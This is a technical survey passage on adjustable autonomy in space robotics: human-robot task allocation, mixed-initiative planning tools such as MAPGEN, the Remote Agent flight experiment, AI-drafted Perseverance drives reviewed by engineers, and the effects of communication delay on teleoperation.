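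The TaskBoard software could answer a whole group of questions in advance. A RAP above the primitives can name an agent, which either the planner or the user can supply. If the agent is a person, the sequencer sets the primitives below to teleoperated. If the agent is the robot, it sets them to autonomous. Naming the robot as the agent for the battery task therefore has this effect:

```
remove-battery               agent: robot
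   move above handle         autonomous
   move down                 autonomous
   close gripper             autonomous
   lift                      autonomous
   move to the side          autonomous
   let go                    autonomous
```

One decision replaces six. It isn't final either, because the user can change the level of autonomy after the RAP has started.

Grouping has a cost, though. Each question is also a pause in which the operator can notice a mistake, and grouping removes the pauses. Kortenkamp and colleagues drew up a list of requirements from their early work that addresses both problems:

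- The user and the planning layer must both be able to change the level of autonomy, including while a sequence is running.
- The user must be able to select groups of tasks for the robot to do alone, without repeated questions.
- The user must be able to insert breakpoints, where the sequencer interrupts an autonomous sequence to ask whether the level should change.
- The sequencer must recognise when a sequence has failed, and it must have methods for asking a person to intervene.

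Their other requirements concerned keeping the robot's memory accurate after a person has acted.

A breakpoint restores a pause where it is most useful. In the battery task, an operator could put one just before the gripper closes, when a misplaced arm could do the most damage. The robot would then ask one question instead of six.

The last requirement on the list depends on cognizant failure, in which a control routine detects that conditions have moved outside the range where it works and alerts a higher layer. Dorais and colleagues explained that routines need this ability because most of them work only under certain conditions. The TaskBoard's gripper check is similar. If the gap between the jaws doesn't match the width of the handle, the sequencer registers a failed grasp, and a suitable method could call the operator after repeated failures.

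Like the safeguards in the arm's skills, this covers only what the sensors measure. The operator will catch other mistakes only by watching or if a breakpoint happens to come at the right time. The number of steps an operator can safely group together therefore depends on how well the robot can check each one.

### Asking for consent

In *Adjustable Autonomy with NASA Procedures*, Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues (2008) applied autonomy settings to individual steps of the written procedures people use to operate the International Space Station. They interviewed flight controllers and chose three settings: manual, automated and consent. Under the consent setting, the software asks for permission before performing the step. This setting matches the fifth level of Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

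The consent setting in the later system resembles the semi-autonomous setting in 3T. In 3T, an operator who doesn't want the robot to do a step can do it instead, and the task continues. In the later system, if the operator refuses consent, the step fails and the software stops the procedure, because the setting doesn't offer a way for the operator to take over the step.

Settings can apply to a whole procedure, a step, or an individual instruction within a step. An instruction without its own setting uses its step's setting, and a step without one uses the procedure's. An operator could therefore group steps and add a breakpoint with just two settings, by setting a procedure to automated and its tenth step to consent. The software would run the first nine steps, ask once for consent, and continue if the operator agreed.

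The person who writes the procedure can limit these choices. Some actions have to be manual because the equipment lacks the necessary sensors or because a person is better at making the decision. Mission rules may also require human approval before an action. Where either a person or the software could do a step, the procedure contains instructions for both. Operators can then automate more steps as they gain confidence, without the expense of rewriting and recertifying the procedure.

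For manual steps, the software prompted the operator and waited for confirmation that the step was finished. It could also prompt for information it could not measure, such as whether the operator smelled smoke. This extends the method to steps that no sensor can check, but without an independent test of success, an operator who confirms a step by mistake can make the procedure move on too early.

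Schreckenghost and colleagues also wrote 16 procedures for Centaur, a humanoid robot at Johnson Space Center, and had tried five of them by the time they published. Some procedures combined robot commands with manual steps. For example, the software prompted the supervisor to verify that the robot's base was available, and sent the movement commands only after the supervisor did. The team suggested that a request for consent could also lead a supervisor to turn their attention back to the robot and confirm that earlier actions had worked and that the robot was ready for the next one.

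The test of the space station version used a detailed simulation of the station's power system, in which a switch had tripped unexpectedly. An operator first performed all 16 steps of the diagnostic procedure manually. In a second run, the software performed eight of them. Both runs succeeded, and the second appeared to be faster, mainly because the operator no longer had to find the right display page before reading a value or sending a command. The timing evidence was anecdotal, so it is a poor guide to how much time automation saves. The test showed that an operator can change who performs a step just before a run without changing the procedure.

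## Editing and advising the robot's plan

Changing who performs a step does not change the rest of the plan, but edits at the planning layer can affect everything scheduled afterwards. There, a person can change which tasks the plan contains, when they happen and who is responsible for them. People and planners therefore work in a loop, which researchers call mixed-initiative planning. The person gives goals, the planner proposes a plan, the person changes something, and the planner rebuilds the plan around the change without breaking any hard constraint, a rule that every valid plan must satisfy.

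Kortenkamp and colleagues argued in 1997 for letting people edit and advise on a robot's plan. A planner can compare many courses of action quickly, but the number of possible plans grows rapidly with the number of tasks. A person can rule out whole branches of that search and supply facts the software lacks. They described the ideal as a collaboration among equals, but admitted that in practice the software is rarely, if ever, the human's equal.

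### Editing the TaskBoard plan

For the TaskBoard, the experiment bay that a robot arm maintained, the planner turned the user's chosen jobs into a plan that gave each task a default agent and start and end times. The user could click "Edit Plan" to change the agents or times, then click "Replan". The planner added the changes as new constraints and displayed a new plan. The user repeated these steps until satisfied with the plan.

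The planner assembled its plans from operators, which are descriptions of actions with their requirements and results. (In this sense an operator is a piece of code, not a person.) The one for replacing crystals describes a job that needs a robot and a human together. In simplified form:

```
OPERATOR replace-crystals
  purpose:        crystals replaced
  agents:         a robot and a human
  must be true:   bay is open
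  steps, in order:
     1. robot holds crystals up to the monitor  )  "covers": one must
        human watches the display               )  span the other
     2. robot replaces the crystals
  result:         crystals replaced
```

The "covers" relation links the timing of the first step's two halves, so if the expert is free only at three o'clock, the robot's half has to move to three o'clock too. The user could name a different expert, but assigning a second robot to watch the display would break the operator's rule about agents. The planner also can't schedule the crystals before the cover removal, because the bay has to be open.

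Kortenkamp and colleagues hard-coded the safety precautions because the robot was meant for hazardous places, and left scheduling preferences to the astronauts. They also described users interrupting the planner during execution to change the plan. However, the planning window they built was for use before any task started, so the TaskBoard is better evidence for editing a plan in advance than for editing one already running.

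Dorais and colleagues imagined the same loop at a Mars base. At the morning review, the crew notices that a wick in the water system needs changing days early, or that yesterday's soil analysis justifies more samples. The crew enters the change and the software revises the plan. Dorais and colleagues wanted the crew to be able to inspect the plan at interim stages and compare it with the previous version, which matters because one edit can move tasks the crew didn't change.

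### Advice, constraints and direct edits

Suppose someone planning a rover's day wants a photograph at noon. If they give this as advice, the planner treats it as a preference and may choose 12:40 if noon would disrupt the rest of the plan too much. If they make it a constraint, every valid plan must include the photograph at noon, so there is no valid plan if that is impossible. If they edit the plan directly, they place the photograph at noon themselves, and the software might only report which rules that breaks.

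In *Domain Metatheories* (2000), Karen Myers of SRI International, a research institute in California, complained that most planners were "black boxes" that turned goals into plans and left the user little influence. Users also couldn't be expected to give advice about the planner's internal variables. Myers therefore added a layer of description to a trip planner. Features distinguish ways of doing the same thing, such as travel by air, land or water. Roles describe what something is used for in a plan, such as carrier or accommodation. Measures rank the options, for example by comfort or affordability.

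Users could give two kinds of advice. Role advice concerns what to use, such as three-star hotels with ensuite rooms for a holiday in Scotland. Method advice concerns the approach, such as not flying between cities less than 200 miles apart. The software converted both into restrictions on the planner's choices.

An early version enforced these restrictions as hard constraints, so the user got no plan if the planner couldn't satisfy all the advice. Myers (2000) compared two remedies in *Planning with Conflicting Advice*. Soft enforcement prefers choices that fit the advice but drops any advice that causes a conflict. It is fast, but the resulting plan may follow less of the advice than another plan could. Local maxima search tries different subsets of the advice, enforcing each strictly, and finds better combinations the longer it runs.

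For example, a traveller rejects short flights and any layover longer than 90 minutes, but the only available route has a two-hour layover. The planner returns nothing if it enforces the advice strictly, but under soft enforcement it returns this route, which is probably more useful, provided the traveller is told which piece of advice the route violates.

The software could also use the measures to help people who didn't yet know what to ask for. It could bias one run towards cheap, uncomfortable trips and another towards expensive, comfortable ones, then show the user both plans. These biases only changed the order in which the planner tried its options, so they never ruled out a plan.

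Advice is also a fairly safe way to let people influence a planner. A mistake in Myers's descriptive layer could produce a surprising plan, or none, but it couldn't make an illegal plan legal, because the underlying rules stayed the same. A direct edit can make a plan illegal unless something checks it. *PASSAT* (Myers, Tyson and colleagues, 2002) moved further towards direct editing with a tool that helped people write plans from templates of standard procedures.

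### Goals and commands for Remote Agent

NASA's Deep Space 1 probe tested Remote Agent in flight. Remote Agent combined a planner, an executive that carried out the plans, and a program that diagnosed faults. Ground controllers could send it goals, such as running the ion engine for at most 12 hours, instead of a list of timed commands. Remote Agent stored the goals in a mission profile, which controllers could edit by radio.

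Before the flight, Dorais and colleagues listed four ways of mixing ground commands with onboard planning:

- The ground controls the spacecraft entirely, with traditional command sequences.
- The ground sends conditional sequences, and the onboard software recovers from faults as it executes them.
- The spacecraft follows its own plan while also executing individual commands from the ground.
- The spacecraft makes and executes its own plans with no ground interaction.

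*Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) later divided the range into six levels, which gave more detail about who writes the plan. At the third level, people wrote a complete plan on the ground and sent it straight to the executive. At the fourth, they sent it to the onboard planner as a set of goals, and the planner confirmed it before passing it on. At the fifth, they left the planner to expand some of the goals. At the sixth, they sent only goals.

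The middle levels were possible because the planner handled goals and actions in the same way. A controller could schedule a particular action, and the planner would check it against its model of the spacecraft and add whatever else the action required. If the controller scheduled a picture of an asteroid, for instance, the planner would add the turn that pointed the camera at it.

During the Remote Agent experiment, the onboard planner took 50 to 90 minutes to produce each plan. The spacecraft team was less comfortable with the planner than with the other parts of Remote Agent, so the developers ran an identical copy on the ground to predict what the onboard planner would do.

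### The flight experiment of May 1999

Nayak, Bernard and colleagues had intended to begin with a cautious 12-hour run, using a plan made on the ground (*Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, 1999). An earlier spacecraft problem used up the time, and the mission's managers agreed to go directly to a two-day scenario with onboard planning. The scenario started on the morning of Monday 17 May.

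Within hours, telemetry showed the planner unexpectedly searching for a plan along a different path than it had in rehearsal. The team eventually discovered that the file of asteroid targets on the spacecraft differed from the file on the ground, so the planner had been solving a slightly different problem. It still found a correct plan, and it made a new one after the team simulated a stuck switch that kept the camera on.

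At around 7 a.m. on Tuesday, controllers realised that Remote Agent hadn't shut down the ion engine when it should have. The spacecraft was in no apparent danger and most of Remote Agent was still working, but the plan had stopped advancing. The controllers sent low-level commands to the executive to gather information, then ended the experiment, which had met an estimated 70 per cent of its objectives.

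The fault was in the executive. Two of its threads, parts of a program that run at the same time, depended on signals from each other. The programmers had left out a critical section, a stretch of code that one thread must finish before another can interfere. Usually this made no difference, but in flight the threads happened to run in an order that left each waiting indefinitely for the other. Nicola Muscettola, one of the developers, told the trade journalist McHale that the bug had never appeared in about 3,000 runs on Earth.

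The engineers quickly wrote a patch, but the mission's managers declined to send it because it had not been tested enough. They accepted a new scenario instead. The team designed a six-hour run that covered the remaining objectives and tested it overnight in about ten hours. They also prepared a procedure in case the threads locked up again, which they thought very unlikely.

The new scenario ran on Friday 21 May and hit another fault. A message about the engine's state went missing, so Remote Agent's record no longer matched the engine's actual state, and Remote Agent stopped the start-up sequence. The mismatch turned out to be harmless, and the rest of the run continued. Nayak and colleagues counted 100 per cent of the objectives as met. The objectives were a checklist of abilities to demonstrate, such as planning on board and replanning after a failure, so they could all be met despite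 two unplanned faults in a week.

Sending new goals on Tuesday would not have helped, because the executive was stuck and could not have carried out a new plan. The controllers needed access below the planning layer, which they had through low-level commands and a single command that switched Remote Agent off. Goals were more useful for the recovery, because the team could describe a new six-hour mission without writing every command. Muscettola credited onboard planning with letting them finish so quickly.

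### How operators used MAPGEN

The Mars Exploration Rovers, Spirit and Opportunity, landed in January 2004. People on Earth planned each rover's day in advance because the signal delay made it impractical to direct activities one at a time. During the main mission, they had 19.5 hours to study the latest data, agree on a plan and prepare the commands. Scientists requested more observations than a rover could make, to avoid wasting any of its capacity, so somebody had to decide which ones to leave out.

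*Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, by Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, describes planning software that combined a constraint-based planner from NASA's Ames Research Center with APGEN, an older plan editor from JPL. APGEN alone allowed only direct edits. A person placed each activity at a fixed time, and APGEN calculated resource use and flagged broken rules but couldn't help fix them.

The Ames planner added flexibility by keeping the whole range of start times that would satisfy the constraints on an activity, rather than a single time. Suppose three pictures of the sky have to be at least 30 minutes apart, and the plan has them at 10:00, 10:30 and 11:00. If the operator drags the first to 10:20, MAPGEN moves the others to 10:50 and 11:20. If the last picture has to start by 11:25, the operator can't drag the first beyond 10:25.

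The rover wasn't allowed to drive and move its arm at the same time, so the planner had to choose an order, sometimes arbitrarily because either would work. Dragging an activity normally preserved the planner's order and pushed the other activity along. Dragging it with a "super-move" relaxed these arbitrary orderings until the operator had finished, so the two activities could swap places.

Operators could also choose how much of the planning to automate:

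- **Plan all** searched for a plan that fitted in as much science as possible.
- **Plan selected goals** added the chosen observations to the existing plan.
- **Place selected goals** added one activity as close as possible to a time the operator picked.

They rarely used the first. It worked well by its own measure, producing nearly the largest possible number of observations. But the operator had to present the plan at a daily approval meeting, defend it to scientists and engineers, and sign off on it. A plan produced all at once was too hard to analyse in the time available, and its structure often made no intuitive sense. It also ignored preferences that nobody had managed to encode, such as which cuts the scientists would mind least.

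Operators preferred to add a few observations at a time, and they resisted taking responsibility for a plan whose development they hadn't followed. Repeating the second command gave a result similar to planning everything at once, but it let operators understand and adjust the plan as it grew. They also had a complete plan ready at almost any moment, which was useful when a deadline was approaching.

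MAPGEN supported this way of working by changing the plan as little as possible. It kept a reference schedule of the activities' previous times and, after each edit, chose new times close to them. If adding one photograph had rearranged the whole day, the operator would have had to learn the plan again. The same method let operators sketch rough times for activities not yet in the plan and then have the planner fit them in.

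### What MAPGEN's operators still lacked

Bresina and colleagues considered explanations MAPGEN's clearest shortcoming. Operators needed to know why an activity wouldn't fit in the plan, or why they couldn't drag it any further. MAPGEN could list a minimal set of constraints that could not all be satisfied, but during planning the list could contain hundreds of them. Only the developers used the lists produced during planning, and they used them for debugging. They later shortened typical examples about tenfold by merging chains of related constraints.

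MAPGEN also lacked a way to express preferences. A scientist could require a reading between 10:00 and 15:00 but could not tell the planner that noon would be best. The reference schedule partly made up for this, because an operator could place the reading near noon and rely on the planner to keep it nearby. In Myers's terms, MAPGEN handled constraints well but advice poorly, and its developers were working with Myers to add methods from advisable planning.

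Some of the operators' requests conflicted with how MAPGEN worked. They sometimes wanted to break a rule temporarily while rearranging a plan, but MAPGEN kept the plan consistent at all times because its automatic adjustments depended on that. They also wanted to freeze part of a plan so that the planner would not change it.

The developers based these findings on their own observations and made no controlled comparison with manual planning, so the findings don't show how much extra science MAPGEN produced. However, they observed people doing real work under time pressure, which was not the case in the TaskBoard demonstration. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations* (Bresina and Morris, 2007) reported that the rover teams were still using MAPGEN after more than two years, and that its lessons had influenced the planning system for the next rover mission, Mars Science Laboratory.

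### Onboard planning and AI-drafted drives on Perseverance

The Perseverance rover, which landed in 2021, can do some rescheduling itself. If an activity finishes early, its onboard planner can move later activities forward within limits set by people on the ground. This recovers time and energy that the rover would have spent waiting under a fixed schedule.

In December 2025, JPL also tried automating the choice of route. It used Claude, a generative AI model from Anthropic, to study orbital images and terrain data and draft two drives, each as a series of waypoints. Before sending the commands, engineers reviewed the routes and tested the commands on a simulated copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 telemetry variables. Perseverance then drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later.

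With MAPGEN, people built a plan piece by piece while software enforced the rules. Here the model drafted a whole route, which people then had to judge, much as they would have with "plan all". A route is easier to inspect than a day of interlocking activities because an engineer can lay it over a picture of the ground. Two drives are too few to show how often such drafts would contain a serious mistake or how often reviewers would catch it.

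### Remote advice to driverless cars

When one of Waymo's driverless taxis meets a confusing situation, such as a blocked street, it can send a question to a remote worker, who looks through its cameras and answers or suggests a path. The car's software can reject the suggestion, and it continues to steer and brake throughout. Waymo told a US Senate committee in February 2026 that these workers provide guidance and do not drive the cars remotely. The worker has to understand the scene and answer quickly because a taxi waiting for advice may be blocking traffic, whereas a rover can sit still while people meet to approve its plan.

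## How communication delay limits the layer a person can command

Unlike a parked rover, an arm pressing on a bolt can't wait for commands from Earth, because the force at its wrist may change several times before anyone on the ground sees the first change. The relevant delay is the round trip, the time between sending a command and seeing the first sign of its effect. *Teleoperation With Time Delay* (Penin and Matsumoto, 2002) puts it at 5 to 7 seconds for robots orbiting the Earth. The signal's travel takes well under a second, and processing at relay stations accounts for most of the rest.

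### Why late feedback makes an arm unstable

An operator steers a robot arm by correcting the errors they see. Suppose the arm swings from side to side once a second and the picture arrives half a second late. When the operator sees the arm at the far left and pushes right, it is already at the far right, so the push drives it further out. A delay of D seconds reverses the correction for any swing that takes 2D seconds. If the correction is also strong enough at that frequency, each swing is larger than the last. Gentler steering keeps the arm stable, but with a delay of 7 seconds the swing to avoid takes 14 seconds, so the operator has to move very slowly.

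Force feedback makes the effects of delay worse. An operator who only watches a screen can interrupt the feedback loop by holding still. If motors push on the handle, a late force moves the operator's hand, and the handle sends that movement to the robot as a new command, even if the operator didn't intend it.

Rank, Shi and colleagues (2010), in *Perception of Delay in Haptic Telepresence Systems*, asked people to move a handle back and forth against a simulated spring whose force arrived late. For short delays, the largest error in the force is approximately:

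ΔF ≈ k × A × ω × τ

Here k is the stiffness of the spring, A is how far the hand moves to each side, ω is 2π times the number of cycles per second, and τ is the delay. With a stiffness of 65 newtons per metre and a hand moving 15 cm to each side once a second, a delay of 50 milliseconds makes the force wrong by up to 3 newtons, compared with a maximum spring force of just under 10 newtons. People began to notice the delay at about 36 to 47 milliseconds, depending on how they moved. The apparatus allowed stable interaction only with delays of up to 150 milliseconds.

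Delayed force feedback can mislead an operator even when the arm is stable. *Framework for Human Haptic Perception With Delayed Force Feedback*, by Fu, van Paassen and colleagues, reports experiments in which the delay led people to underestimate the mass, damping and stiffness of what they were touching. Someone who underestimates stiffness may press too hard.

Engineers at JPL wanted to control robots in orbit from the ground through relay satellites, which they expected to add a delay of half a second to two seconds. *Time-delayed operation of a telerobot via geosynchronous relay* concluded that such delays made direct control with force reflection infeasible.

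### Moving and then waiting

Operators without force feedback usually avoid instability by making a small movement, waiting for the delayed image to show it, and then making the next one.

Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, measured how long operators took to pick up a small block with a remote manipulator at delays of 0, 1.0, 2.1 or 3.2 seconds. The manipulator could move in two directions and grasp, and the operators could see it clearly. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, extended the work to more complex tasks. Most operators adopted the move-and-wait strategy without instruction, and so consistently that Ferrell could predict their completion times from trials without a delay.

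*A Brief Survey of Telerobotic Time Delay Mitigation* gives the completion time as:

t = t_r + Σ(t_m + t_w) + N(t_r + t_d) + t_g + t_d

- **N** is the number of movements, which rises with the difficulty of the task.
- **t_d** is the delay and **t_r** is the operator's reaction time.
- **t_m** is the duration of each movement and **t_w** is any waiting after it beyond the delay itself.
- **t_g** is the time needed to grasp the object.

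Each movement adds one delay to the total time, and the grasp adds one more. If picking up the block takes four movements, a 1-second delay adds 5 seconds and a 3.2-second delay adds 16. Ferrell found that the number of waits depended on the logarithm of the ratio of the distance moved to the permitted error, so each halving of the permitted error adds roughly the same number of waits.

*Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay* (Black, 1970) repeated Ferrell's test, replacing his rudimentary manipulator with an arm that could move and turn in every direction. Three people did easier and harder versions of three tasks: stacking blocks, moving a peg from one hole to another, and lowering a plate over a peg. Black switched off the arm's force feedback and ran videotape between two recorders 67 cm apart to delay the television picture by 3.5 seconds.

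The tasks took about ten times as long with the delay. That ratio was specific to these tasks and this delay, but it followed from a more general relation in which completion time rose linearly with the number of waits. Each wait added slightly more than 3.5 seconds. The delay affected the final positioning most. Without it, the size of the hole in the plate made no clear difference to how long positioning took, but with it, the smaller hole took significantly longer.

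Black's operators also had problems that the number of waits does not explain. Their hands drifted while they waited, and breathing alone could spoil a precise alignment, so Black recommended a brake to hold the controls still. Sometimes they pressed the gripper against the table without feeling the contact. This stopped the gripper from moving sideways, and it could take them several waits to discover why. The delay also made it impossible to judge depth by moving the object quickly back and forth around its target, as they had learned to do without a delay.

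Much shorter delays can also change how people work. In *Quantifying the effects of delays on telerobotic surgical operability*, operators of a surgical robot noticed their control worsen when the delay exceeded about 150 milliseconds, and many alternated between moving and waiting at delays of 200 to 300 milliseconds.

The strategy works only if the task can wait. A block stays where it is while the operator waits, but a moving target doesn't.

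### The cost of each human decision

These experiments suggest a simple model for choosing the layer at which a person should give commands:

added time = number of human decisions that must wait for feedback × round-trip delay

A repair might need 20 movement corrections if a person steers the arm, 5 approvals if the person checks each step, or 1 approval if the person checks only the plan. A 2-second delay is typical of a relay link near Earth, and a 40-minute delay is close to the longest round trip to Mars.

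| What the person decides | Decisions | Added time at 2 seconds | Added time at 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each movement correction (control layer) | 20 | 40 seconds | 13 hours 20 minutes |
| Each step (sequencing layer) | 5 | 10 seconds | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| The whole plan (planning layer) | 1 | 2 seconds | 40 minutes |

With a 2-second delay, a person can reasonably command any layer, and steering a delicate movement by hand may be worth half a minute of waiting. With a 40-minute delay, steering the arm takes more than half a day of waiting, and even approving the steps takes most of a morning.

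The model leaves out errors. If a plan fails and needs a new approval, the operator waits again. When each attempt fails with probability p, a plan needs 1/(1 − p) approvals on average, so it would have to fail four times in five to need as many approvals as the five steps approved separately. This assumes that a failure is harmless and that the robot detects it. A robot that snaps a bolt on its first attempt can't try again, and that risk can justify checking each step even with a 40-minute delay.

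Bandwidth, the amount of data a link can carry each second, can matter more than the delay. A one-megabyte picture takes over 13 minutes to send at 10 kilobits per second, however close the robot is. The Japanese satellite ETS-VII had 1.5 megabits per second for its robot experiments. Penin and Matsumoto reported that this was enough for two video pictures, one refreshed three times a second and the other once a second. Operators may manage with less, since McCandlish (1967) found in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation* that seeing the work only intermittently didn't seem to impair people moving a simulated block.

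The model also assumes that the operator must wait before every decision. An operator who can predict the result of a movement doesn't have to stop after it, and several engineers tried to use prediction to reduce the waiting.

### Predictive displays and teleautonomy

A predictive display shows a computer model of the robot that responds to the operator's controls immediately. The operator works with the model, and the real robot carries out the same movements when the commands arrive. If the model is accurate, the operator can make all 20 corrections without waiting for a picture from the robot after each one.

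Some displays draw the model over the delayed video, which makes errors in the model easy to spot. Penin and Matsumoto found that the two are hard to keep aligned and that misalignment stresses operators. Most systems at the time of their survey used separate screens, so the operator worked from the graphics and checked the delayed video, which was more faithful.

Penin and Matsumoto called the limit of this approach the Roseborough dilemma. Commands based on a poor model miss their target or press too hard, but if the model were perfect, engineers could program the whole task in advance and nobody would need to steer. In practice, the model only has to be good enough for a compliant arm to absorb the remaining error. If the display puts a hole 3 mm from its true position, an arm that yields on contact may still slide the peg in, while a stiff one will jam it.

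Conway, Volz and Walker developed prediction further in 1990 with what they called teleautonomy. An ordinary predictive display stays in step with the robot, one delay ahead of what the operator sees on video. In teleautonomy, the operator steers the simulated robot along a path, the software stores the path, and the real robot follows it at its own speed. The operator had three controls over this process:

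- Releasing the **time clutch** let the simulation run faster than the robot. An operator might draw a simple route in 20 seconds that takes the robot 60 seconds to follow, and then have 40 seconds for a careful alignment before the robot catches up.
- Releasing the **position clutch** let the operator move the simulated robot without adding to the stored path, for example to try several grasps before choosing one.
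- The **time brake** let the operator back up and discard stored movements if something went wrong.

Running ahead of the robot hides the delay, but it also commits the robot to movements in conditions the operator hasn't seen yet. If a part has shifted, every stored movement after that point may be wrong. The operator's brake command is also delayed, so something at the robot's end has to stop the arm first.

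### Keeping reflexes at the robot

To handle the delay, JPL divided the control system between two places. In *Supervisory Autonomous Local-Remote Control System Design*, Zimmerman and Backes described a local site, with the operator and the model of the worksite, and a remote site, where software controlled the forces and checked for problems. They expected delays of 8 to 9 seconds between the ground and the planned space station. The station would have no permanent crew at first, and they estimated it would be in use only about 13 per cent of the time, so work done from the ground could be valuable.

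As with JPL's earlier telerobot, the operator matches wire-frame models to the camera picture and tests a sequence of commands in simulation before sending it. The matching also corrects the computer's model of the worksite. *A prototype ground-remote telerobot control system* (Backes, Beahan and colleagues, 1994) described each command as a choice of an object and a type of skill, such as grasping a module or opening a door.

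At the robot, a dispatcher issues the commands one at a time while monitors check the forces, the joint limits and the progress of the movement. If a command ends normally, the dispatcher starts the next one. Otherwise, it looks up the type of failure in a table, runs the matching reflex, deletes the remaining commands and reports which reflex it used. If the arm dropped a module while moving it and the remaining commands stayed in the queue, the arm would go on to push an empty gripper into the slot and tighten bolts with no module in place, and the operator would see none of it for several seconds.

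Earlier work had convinced the JPL team that software should monitor and control such events where the information arises. The operator still had to check that the stored model of the worksite was consistent, because the system did not do so automatically. An object wrongly placed in the model could therefore pass through planning and simulation, and only the robot's own sensors would reveal the mistake.

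The team tested versions of this system over real and artificial delays:

- From JPL in California, they controlled an industrial robot inspecting a rocket booster at Kennedy Space Center in Florida, with a delay of 2 to 3 seconds.
- From a trailer about 90 metres from the laboratory, they controlled JPL's own robots with delays of up to 9 seconds.
- Over the internet, they controlled a simulated arm at Texas A&M University with a delay of roughly 1 to 3 seconds.

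Backes concluded from laboratory experiments that people on the ground could safely control station robots through supervised autonomy. The tests show that this division of control works, but neither account gives failure rates, so it is unclear how often a reflex had to prevent a failure.

### Neglect as another kind of delay

An operator who turns away from a robot also creates a delay, even if the link is instant. Goodrich, Olsen and colleagues (2001), in *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy*, used this similarity to choose levels of autonomy for two small wheeled robots controlled by one person. They drew curves relating a robot's effectiveness to how long the operator had neglected it.

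The curve for a teleoperated robot starts high and drops almost vertically, because the robot is very useful under close control but fails soon after the operator looks away. The curve for a fully autonomous robot is flat but low. In Goodrich and colleagues' system, such a robot could only wander and map its surroundings, which it did equally well with or without attention. A robot following waypoints falls in between and stays useful until it reaches the last one. The researchers wanted designers to delay the drop in each curve as long as possible.

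They drew these curves to illustrate the idea and did not measure them. In their first planned experiment, people would drive a robot around the top floor of a building while counting backward from 3,653 by sevens, to test how much distraction each type of control could tolerate.

Comparing neglect with communication delay is useful but incomplete. An operator who returns to a neglected robot can steer it directly again at once, although they may need time to work out what has happened. Communication delay prevents an operator on Earth from ever steering a Mars rover this way, even if they watch it all day.

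### Commanding robots on the ground from orbit

Moving the person closer to the robot also shortens the delay. Astronauts orbiting Mars could control a robot on the surface with a delay of about a second or less, so 20 corrections would require under half a minute of waiting instead of 13 hours. NASA, the European Space Agency (ESA) and the German Aerospace Center (DLR) have rehearsed this by letting crew on the International Space Station control robots on Earth.

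| Experiment | Round-trip delay | Commands available | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA Surface Telerobotics, 2013 | Under 1 second | Task sequences, with some direct driving commands | Three astronauts used a rover to survey a site and to lay out and inspect a mock radio antenna |
| DLR and Roscosmos Kontur-2, from 2015 | 20 to 30 milliseconds | Force-feedback joystick | Cosmonauts felt contact forces from robots in Germany during short passes overhead |
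| ESA Interact, 2015 | Just under 1 second | Driving, and arm control with force feedback | An astronaut twice drove a rover to a task board and put a close-fitting peg into a hole |
| DLR and ESA SUPVIS Justin, 2017–18 | About 0.8 seconds | Whole tasks, chosen on a tablet | Astronauts had a humanoid robot inspect and service solar equipment |
| ESA and DLR Analog-1, 2019 | 0.77 to 0.85 seconds | Driving, and arm control with force feedback in every direction | An astronaut collected rock samples |

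Kontur-2 had a short delay because it used a direct radio link, which was available only while the station was above the horizon. The other experiments used relay satellites. In the Interact experiment, the astronaut Andreas Mogensen needed about 45 minutes for the first drive and insertion and less than 10 for the second, so practice made far more difference than the delay could have.

SUPVIS Justin and Analog-1 had almost the same delay but used different levels of control because the work differed. SUPVIS Justin offered only whole tasks, since engineers knew the solar equipment in advance and could program the robot to handle it. Analog-1 relied on direct control of the arm because an astronaut had to choose and grasp irregular rocks by eye and feel.

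Surface Avatar, led by DLR with ESA as a partner, combines both approaches. The astronaut has a tablet, a joystick and a force-feedback device, and can give a robot a whole task or take over its arm. In July 2025, the astronaut Jonny Kim used the system to command a team of four robots at DLR's site near Munich. In one task, collecting sample containers, the four-legged robot Spot found its own way across the terrain, while Kim guided the humanoid Rollin' Justin with a mix of direct control and ready-made commands. In a second, a rover carried another four-legged robot, Bert, to the entrance of a mock cave, which Bert then explored.

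These were demonstrations by a few trained astronauts at prepared sites. They show that one person can move between layers during a task with a delay of just under a second, but they don't measure how much time this saves or how many errors it prevents compared with staying at one layer.

### When a longer delay does not mean a higher layer

According to Penin and Matsumoto's survey, engineers usually used direct control with force feedback for short delays, predictive displays for delays of several seconds, and supervisory control for delays of several minutes. As a rule of thumb, the longer the delay, the higher the layer at which a person should give commands. The cost model supports this rule only if the layers below can carry out those commands.

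Direct control can work at longer delays than the rule suggests. *Ground–Space Bilateral Teleoperation of ETS-VII Robot Arm by Direct Bilateral Coupling* (Imaida, Yokokohji and colleagues, 2004) describes an experiment on 22 November 1999 in which operators on the ground controlled an arm on the Japanese satellite ETS-VII, with force feedback and a delay of about 7 seconds. The system remained stable while they traced a slope and put a peg in a hole. JPL had considered this kind of control infeasible at two seconds. Delay makes direct control slow, but an operator may accept that for a short task that nobody has automated.

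Moving up a layer doesn't always save time either. McCandlish gave operators automatic routines for three difficult parts of moving the simulated block, which were picking it up, finding the hole, and lowering and releasing it. The routines made the task less demanding to watch but did less to shorten it, and operators needed more training to use them. Operators also tended to want to see the work while a routine ran, to reassure themselves that it was doing what they intended. An operator who waits for a picture after every routine still has to wait through the communication delay each time.

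If the robot's own software is too weak, a person may have to work at a low layer despite a very long delay. The ground team couldn't rescue Deep Space 1's stalled Remote Agent with new goals and had to use low-level commands. Similarly, JPL's door-opening arm would have failed the same way if given the same command again, until Backes changed its controller.

The Mars rover Opportunity is the clearest example. In April 2005, it drove into a ripple of soft sand. Its software measured progress by wheel rotation, so the wheels kept turning after the rover had almost stopped moving, and they dug themselves in. Engineers on Earth spent about five weeks getting it out with short wheel movements, checking the results before sending more. Ferrell's operators had used the same move-and-wait strategy with a block, but at the delay between Earth and Mars the rule would recommend sending only plans.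 Afterwards, the engineers relied more on camera images to measure how far the rover had moved, so that it could detect slipping wheels and stop by itself.

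## Human control at every layer in NASA life support and shuttle arm tests

Engineers at NASA's Johnson Space Center supervised life-support machinery on their own site, so they had no communication delay and could intervene at whichever layer suited the job. In autumn 1997, they ran 3T for months in a closed-chamber trial, Phase III of a series of life-support tests. The trial lasted far longer than demonstrations such as the TaskBoard. The four crew members in the chamber spent an hour and a half a day on maintenance and repair.

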